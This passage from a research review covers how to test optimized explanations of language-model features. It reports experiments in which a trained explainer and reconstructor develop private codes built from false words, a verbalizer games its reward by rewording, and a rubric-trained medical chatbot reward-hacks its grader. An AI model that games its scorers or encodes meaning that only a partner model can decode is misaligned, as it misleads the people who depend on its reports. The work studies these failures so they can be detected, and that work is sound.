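In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether pairs develop such codes on their own. The experiments used small language models trained on 120,000 stories with a fixed structure. In the main version, each story mentions a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation between these two groups of details, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending. An NLA then described the whole story, and Dingeto changed one claim in the description at a time and measured how much the reconstruction score fell, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

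In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA wrote that Mia was at the market carrying a mirror, then painted and finally found a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing the one true claim, "Mia", lowered the score by only 0.01. Changing "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11, and "paint" by 0.14. The reconstructor was relying on three false words, one of which described an activity that hadn't happened yet. Dingeto calls wording like this a private code if only the pair that trained together can decode it.

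To check that, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without using the pair's explanations. The original reconstructor had depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the slots that carried codes, while the independent one depended on only 8% to 23%. It still depended on the true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using explanations. The overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. Another reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and word order, gave nearly the same results.

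All five NLAs trained in the standard way developed codes. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the language model itself to keep the relevant facts easy to read from its activations. In those runs, swapping the reconstructor changed the score by only about 0.003. But this method only works during the language model's own training, so it can't help explain a finished model.

### Codes in full-sized models

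The evidence for private codes is much weaker outside these toy stories. Dingeto also tested Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. Paraphrasing its explanations kept 89% of the score, while masking the content words left only 4%, which suggests that the score depends on the text's general meaning. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims affected the score, although the test isn't very sensitive and the true figure could be higher.

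Dingeto tried to raise that figure by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. Two training methods increased the reward, but a separate check of individual claims found no real change, with 2.1% before training and 2.5% and 2.0% after it. The verbalizer had learned to merge and reword its sentences, which changed what the reward counted. This is another measured Goodhart effect, and an unusually clear one, because the reward rose without a real change in the quantity it was meant to measure.

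Paraphrasing does not rule out private codes, however, because if "market" is a code for a forest, a paraphrase will probably still mention a market. Swapping the reconstructor is a better test, and Denamganaï did this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A reconstructor turned the NLA's explanation and each statement into vectors, and the score was the share of false versions that lay further from the explanation than the true statement did. Because all the vectors being compared come from the same reconstructor, Gemma's reconstructor can be used to score Qwen's explanations and vice versa.

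Some statements are easy to pick out without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversation. A gain of 0% means the right explanation was no better than a wrong one, and 100% means a perfect ranking. For Qwen's explanations, Qwen's reconstructor gained 17.8% and Gemma's gained 18.1%, so training the explainer and reconstructor together gave no advantage. For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's. This advantage looks like a private convention, but it reversed when the true statements were reworded, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The two NLAs also share a developer and a recipe, so this test would not detect any odd conventions they both picked up from the warm start.

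More seriously, neither NLA helped much in telling true statements from similar false ones. A language model gained 12% from reading Qwen's explanations and about 25% from reading Gemma's, compared with almost 100% from reading the conversation itself. Yet the explanations were good for identifying which conversation they came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for most of the methods that read Qwen's explanations or activations. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can contain this information without describing the activation correctly.

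### What carries over to a fixed scorer

A private code can develop only if the scorer can learn it. If the simulator or generation test is fixed, the explainer can't establish a new meaning for "market" and can only exploit associations the scorer already has. SAEExplainer and most of the revision loops use fixed scorers.

Some feature scorers fall between fixed and jointly trained. Choi and colleagues used a preliminary simulator to select descriptions, then trained the final simulator on them. One round of this leaves little opportunity for a private code to develop between explainer and simulator. Repeatedly retraining the explainer on the descriptions the simulator scores highest, and the simulator on the explainer's output, would produce something close to an NLA. Checking it would then require swapping in an independent simulator.

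Lek and colleagues kept an old copy of the scorer as a less demanding check. During Flow-NLA training on Qwen, a frozen reconstructor scored the explanations from update 200 at 0.466 and the initial ones at 0.332, so the text had improved by a fixed standard. The current reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on the new explanations but by only 5.7 on the old ones, which shows that it had also adapted to the new style.

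Freezing the scorer doesn't prevent false claims from scoring well. In another experiment, Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones and scored the results with a frozen reconstructor. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the best-scoring false word from a list of 64 common words lowered it by only 0.022. A search over feature explanations could find harmless-looking false details in the same way, because a detail doesn't lower the score if it leaves the simulator's predictions unchanged.

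The tendency towards vagueness probably carries over to feature explainers, and may be worse there. An NLA's explanation has to identify one activation, so a vague explanation earns less reward. But a detection score with random negatives barely penalizes breadth, so adding a penalty for false claims would push a feature explainer towards vague labels.

The decline under extended training is a reason to save explainers at several points and compare them on tests that didn't influence the reward. Bazzani and Mossing saw the best results on some tests at around 100 iterations, but that number depends on their learning rate, batch size and warm start. A feature explainer trained with DPO might peak much sooner or not at all.

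## Testing on contexts and scorers the optimizer never saw

Rescoring explanations on new texts and with a new scorer shows how much of a gain is real. Both checks are easy to spoil by accident, so it helps to plan them before the search begins.

### Splitting the texts

The following order works for selection, revision and training alike:

1. Divide whole documents into a search set, a selection set and a test set. The optimizer can use the search set freely. Researchers use the selection set to choose between finished explanations or training settings, and leave the test set alone until the end. Excerpts from one document share names and topics, so splitting excerpts at random would put near-copies on both sides.
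2. Remove near-duplicates that ended up in different sets, since web text is full of repeated licences, menus and news-agency stories. Compare whole documents rather than the few words around the active token. Otherwise the filter will delete every good example of a feature that responds to a fixed phrase.
3. Sample activating texts from the whole range of activations, and add random texts and hard negatives. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, asking only whether an explanation fits the highest-activating inputs measures recall and nothing else, so the explanation "any text" would pass.
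4. Add a second test set from another source and report it separately. If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the original dataset, only a different source can reveal that the feature needs both words.
5. When training an explainer, hold out whole features too. An SAE can contain several features with nearly the same direction, so keep such groups together.
6. Write down the analysis in advance, including the main measure, the comparison, and what happens to features with too few texts.
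7. Open the test set once. Score the original and optimized explanations together, in random order and without labels. If the result leads to any change in the method, the test set has become a selection set and the next version needs a new one.

### How many texts it takes to detect a gain of 0.05

Take a detection score on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, and score both explanations on the same texts. For each text, let $d$ be 1 if only the new explanation leads to the right verdict, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of $d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

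$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{0.05^2}$$

texts. The answer depends on how many verdicts change in either direction.

| Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 212 |
| 10% | 5% | 463 |
| 15% | 10% | 776 |

Scoring the two explanations on separate texts requires many more texts. If they are right 75% and 80% of the time, each would need about 1,090. With the 200 texts Paulo and colleagues used in their main comparisons, and verdicts changing as in the middle row, the smallest gain one could reliably detect for a single feature is about 0.08.

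These figures assume independent texts. If each document supplies five excerpts and the values of $d$ within a document have a correlation of 0.3, the number of texts required grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, from 463 to about 1,020.

The average gain over many features is easier to measure, and it's what matters in most studies. Suppose the true gain varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.10, and verdicts change as in the middle row. A test with 50 texts per feature then needs 41 features, or 2,050 texts. With 200 texts per feature, it still needs 34 features, or 6,800 texts. So it's usually better to add features than to add texts per feature. A simulation score isn't an average over texts, so the simplest approach there is to resample whole documents and features many times and see how much the gain varies.

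### Choosing a different scorer

Testing on new texts can't reveal a scorer's quirks, so the next step is to test with a different scorer. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a pipeline in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote every explanation and ran every evaluation, and the agent could request a score between revisions. A setup like this may produce good explanations, but it has no held-out scorer to confirm that they are good.

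| Held-out scorer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, model from another family | Wording that only the original model rewards | Mistakes that language models share, and flaws in the task |
| Different scoring task | Habits that suit one test, such as breadth under detection | Misreadings, if the same model does both tasks |
| Measured activations on new texts | False claims about what activates the feature | Cases that nobody thought to test |
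| Interventions on the feature | False claims about what the feature does | Errors about what activates it |
| People | Wording that helps a model but not a reader | Patterns that need expertise or close attention |

Swapping in a larger simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, changes only the model and leaves the task's own weaknesses in place. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those weaknesses can matter. They trained a chatbot to answer medical questions, with a language model grading each answer against a checklist. Three judges from different companies then compared the trained chatbot's answers with the original's. Judges who had the checklist preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for what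 they included, and training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate.

A useful held-out task for explanations has the opposite weaknesses to the search score, so it can catch errors that the search score misses. Detection scores can stay high when an explanation is too broad. After a search on them, a good check is precision, the share of texts written to fit the explanation that activate the feature. Generation scores can stay high when an explanation omits some of what activates the feature, so a good check is recall, the share of naturally occurring activating texts that the explanation covers.

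### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second language model provides an independent check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is fairly close to deciding whether a text fits an explanation. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

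If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The denominator is the same correction as for excerpts from one document. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18, and even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

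Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce correlated errors. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect of sharing a developer or base architecture, and finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Upgrading both scorers to the strongest models available might therefore make each more accurate but their errors less independent.

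Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which could exaggerate the problem. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Groups of people did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. That comparison somewhat favors people, because a mistake most of them share is counted as the correct answer.

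A different kind of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with models built to make judgments, including Jev, which Chen used as a simulator. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more capable models. Possible causes include overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the task, but the data can't separate them.

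The obvious danger with feature explanations is that two scorers will both fill in what an explanation leaves out. If an explanation is just "the word stop", both might score it as if it specified a command to stop, giving the search credit for a detail that isn't in the explanation. Nobody has measured the correlation between two scorers' errors on competing explanations of the same feature, though the results of an audit can depend heavily on it.

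### Measured activations and interventions

Running texts through the network gives the actual activations, so no language model has to guess them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an early test of this kind. About 1,700 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL explanations, the top 0.6%, had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 of them.

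To test for false positives, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To test for omissions, GPT-3.5 judged whether text that activated the neuron fit the explanation. These tests gave the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron did not activate on "Thursday" and did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia.

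The original scores came from only ten texts per neuron, five of them random. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will almost never contain the "2001" that would expose the mistake. Huang and colleagues deliberately look for such cases in their test.

Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new F1 score. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the simulation score could still be useful in general. But the result suggests that a search gains little by raising the score from 0.85 to 0.95.

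Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as random neurons did, though their effect was somewhat larger for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more influence, so the layers contained neurons that affected the answer, but the explanations were poor at finding them.

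The intervention result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem. An explanation can be right about what activates a neuron even if that neuron has little influence by itself, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. Their study also doesn't measure a Goodhart effect, since it didn't put lower-scoring explanations through the same tests. The explanations had high scores because Huang and colleagues picked the top-scoring neurons, not because anyone had optimized the wording. But selecting by score also favours explanations that scored high partly by luck, and database users make the same selection when they sort by score.

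### Tests with people

Human raters are expensive and make many mistakes, but careful study design can reduce both problems. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid raters to evaluate explanations of 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. For each explanation, three raters looked at 180 images and marked the ones that contained the described concept. The score was the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations, estimated over the whole dataset.

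Random images rarely contain an uncommon concept, so the researchers used an image–text model, SigLIP, to pick images likely to be informative. They then weighted each image by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability under random sampling divided by its probability under their sampling method, to keep the estimate unbiased. Sampling this way cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three raters would be wrong 13% of the time. For a concept present in one image in 100, false positives would then outnumber true positives by about 15 to 1. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present, which they took from SigLIP. The study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations and cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for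 random sampling and majority voting.

Linear Explanations, the best of the five methods, averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one that tried to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models, did no better than simpler methods, partly because they focused on the highest activations and so produced explanations that were too specific. This compares different methods rather than the same explanations before and after optimization, but it supports testing at lower activation levels.

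Linear Explanations, the winning method, used SigLIP to build its explanations, and SigLIP also helped interpret the ratings. When the researchers instead used the same prior probability for every image, Linear Explanations still came first on both models, but on one of them its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.088 to 0.008. So a human evaluation can favour a method if the same model is used in both writing and scoring its explanations.

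In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues come closer to measuring a Goodhart effect with people. They trained a model to write hints that help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The hints describe features of a text rather than a network, but the method has the same structure as training a feature explainer against a simulator.

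Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read hints from ordinary language models. They trained five small networks to predict these decisions from a text and its hint. They then rewarded a new model for writing hints that, according to the networks' average prediction, would lead people to the right answer. They used 60% of the texts for the networks, 25% for training the new model and 15% for the final test. Each AI text was a rewrite of a human one, and they kept each pair in the same split.

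In the final test, people with these hints were right 63.8% of the time after statistical adjustment, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative and 50.2% without hints. But the simulator had predicted higher accuracy. The table gives its average prediction and people's unadjusted accuracy for hints from four models trained with different rewards.

| What the training rewarded | Simulator's prediction | People's accuracy |
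|---|---|---|
| Simulated human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Simulated decisions of a language model | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Correct answers by the model itself | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Hints that people prefer | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The simulator overestimated people's accuracy only for the model that had trained against it, by 7.5 points. It predicted that this model would lead the second model in the table by 16.1 points, but the actual lead was 8.6, slightly more than half as large. The predictions and the human decisions concern the same new texts, so testing on new texts with the same simulator would have missed the problem. Averaging five networks didn't prevent the overestimate, probably because all five learned from the same decisions and the same language model's internal activations.

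Preferences were a poor substitute for performance. People preferred the hints trained on preferences to ordinary ones 62.2% of the time, but they were about as accurate with these hints as with the other alternatives. A language model was also a poor substitute for people, since with the original hints it was right 76.4% of the time and people were right 51.3% of the time. It's therefore better to test a feature explanation by having people predict which texts activate the feature than by asking which explanation they like.

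### A worked audit

Gains from different scorers have different scales. One way to compare them is to divide each gain by the spread among unoptimized explanations. For each feature, sample several explanations without looking at their scores, and score them with every scorer. Their standard deviation within a feature is the unit for that scorer. Here is an example with invented numbers, using simulation for the search and detection as the held-out score:

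| Test | Average, unoptimized | Spread | Optimized | Gain in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search texts, simulation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| New texts, simulation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| New texts, detection | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

Moving to new texts reduces the gain by 0.5, which suggests that this part was luck with the search contexts. Changing the scorer removes another 0.9, which was specific to the original scorer. The remaining 0.6 appears under both scorers. Someone who tested only on new texts would conclude that three quarters of the gain was real, but less than a third of it remains under the held-out scorer.

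The new texts in this calculation should come from the same source as the search texts and have the same mix of activation levels. Otherwise, the 0.5 would reflect both luck and the explanation's failure on kinds of text the search never covered. That failure is also important, but it should be reported in a separate row.

The gains also have sampling error. If the held-out gain varies between features with a standard deviation of 1.5 spreads, testing 100 features gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 spreads. Testing 20 features would give about −0.1 to 1.3, so the audit couldn't rule out that the entire gain was a Goodhart effect.

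### When the held-out scorer misleads

The 0.6 may be too low. Random errors in the held-out scores don't change the average gain before division, but they widen the spread that it is divided by. If only a share $r$ of the variance among unoptimized explanations reflects real differences, the gain in units of the real spread is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

This is 0.85 when $r = 0.5$ and 1.2 when $r = 0.25$. The search scorer needs the same correction, or the comparison will ignore its noise. Scoring the unoptimized explanations on two separate sets of texts gives an estimate of $r$, because noise from the choice of texts lowers the correlation between the two sets of scores.

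A weak scorer can also miss improvements consistently. Suppose the search correctly changes "the word stop" to "stop, but only after don't or won't". A small model that ignores the condition will score both versions the same, however many texts it judges. One check is to include a few corrections already known to be right, such as SAGE's change from contractions in general to "can't". If the held-out scorer doesn't score the corrected explanations above the originals, a small gain on that scorer is poor evidence that the optimized explanations failed to improve.

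The 0.6 may also be too high, because the two scorers can share quirks. Let $g$ be the real gain and $b$ the gain from the search scorer's quirks, and suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of $b$ carries over to the held-out scorer. Then

$$g + b = 1.5, \qquad g + \rho b = 0.6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = 1.5 - \frac{0.9}{1-\rho}.$$

If the two scorers' errors are uncorrelated, the real gain is 0.6. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the gain falls to about 0.38. If $\rho$ is 0.39, the average error correlation Kohli found between judges, the gain is only about 0.02. These figures aren't estimates for any actual system, because Kohli measured a different task and the calculation assumes that both scorers are equally sensitive to real improvements. But they show why agreement from a second language model may provide much less support than it seems to. A held-out test based on measured activations would make a large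 $\rho$ less likely.

### Stopping when the held-out score turns

Held-out scores can also show when to stop optimizing. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grades from GPT-4o-mini didn't show this because they kept rising, while the grades from the three outside judges levelled off. At the first check, the outside judges unanimously rejected 39% of the checklist points that GPT-4o-mini had newly awarded on medical questions, and by the end they rejected 65%. The chatbot's score on an external medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

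With a stronger grader, the benchmark score was still rising at the last check. The right stopping point therefore depends on the grader, and one can't carry it over from another project. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once, so even with the same grader, the score might peak at a different point in a second run.

Scores fluctuate from check to check, so a single drop isn't a good reason to stop optimizing. A sensible rule is to schedule the checks in advance, then stop and return to the best version once two or three scores in a row fall below its score by more than the standard error of the difference between two versions on the same texts.

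Going back to the best-scoring version is itself a selection, and it inflates the score. Suppose a researcher saves an explainer 20 times, all 20 versions are equally good, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best-scoring version will appear to be 0.037 better than average. Versions scored on the same texts share some of their errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training experiment in which the average score rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third and then declined. The paper describes the p-value for the chosen version as "unadjusted for checkpoint selection".

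A scorer used to decide when to stop optimizing has influenced the result, so it no longer counts as held out. The final test needs another scorer as well as unused texts. The reusable holdout can let researchers reuse a set of texts for longer, but it doesn't protect against a scorer's quirks. Checking often with a second language model and saving human ratings or interventions for the final version requires fewer resources.

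Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They had the chatbot write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the checklist. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the outside judges' grades peaked. A feature explainer has no checklist to remove, so this method would need an equivalent.

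### What to report

Readers can judge an optimized explanation only if they know how hard the search tried and what it had access to. A paper should therefore give:

- the number of candidates, revision rounds and saved versions, including failed runs and features left out
- the source of each set of texts, how the researchers split them, and the number of texts at each activation level
- the models and instructions for the explainer and every scorer, and which scores influenced any decision
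- scores for the original and optimized explanations on the search texts, on new texts and under the held-out scorer, both in raw form and in units of the unoptimized spread
- scores for shuffled explanations and for the best rule that ignores explanations, on the same test texts
- uncertainty that accounts for variation between features and documents, and between training runs if there are several
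- the length of the explanations before and after optimization
- how many times anyone opened the test set, and what changed afterwards

Publishing the explanations themselves, including the rejected candidates, matters at least as much. Other researchers can then test them with scorers created after the search, which the optimizer could not have adapted to.
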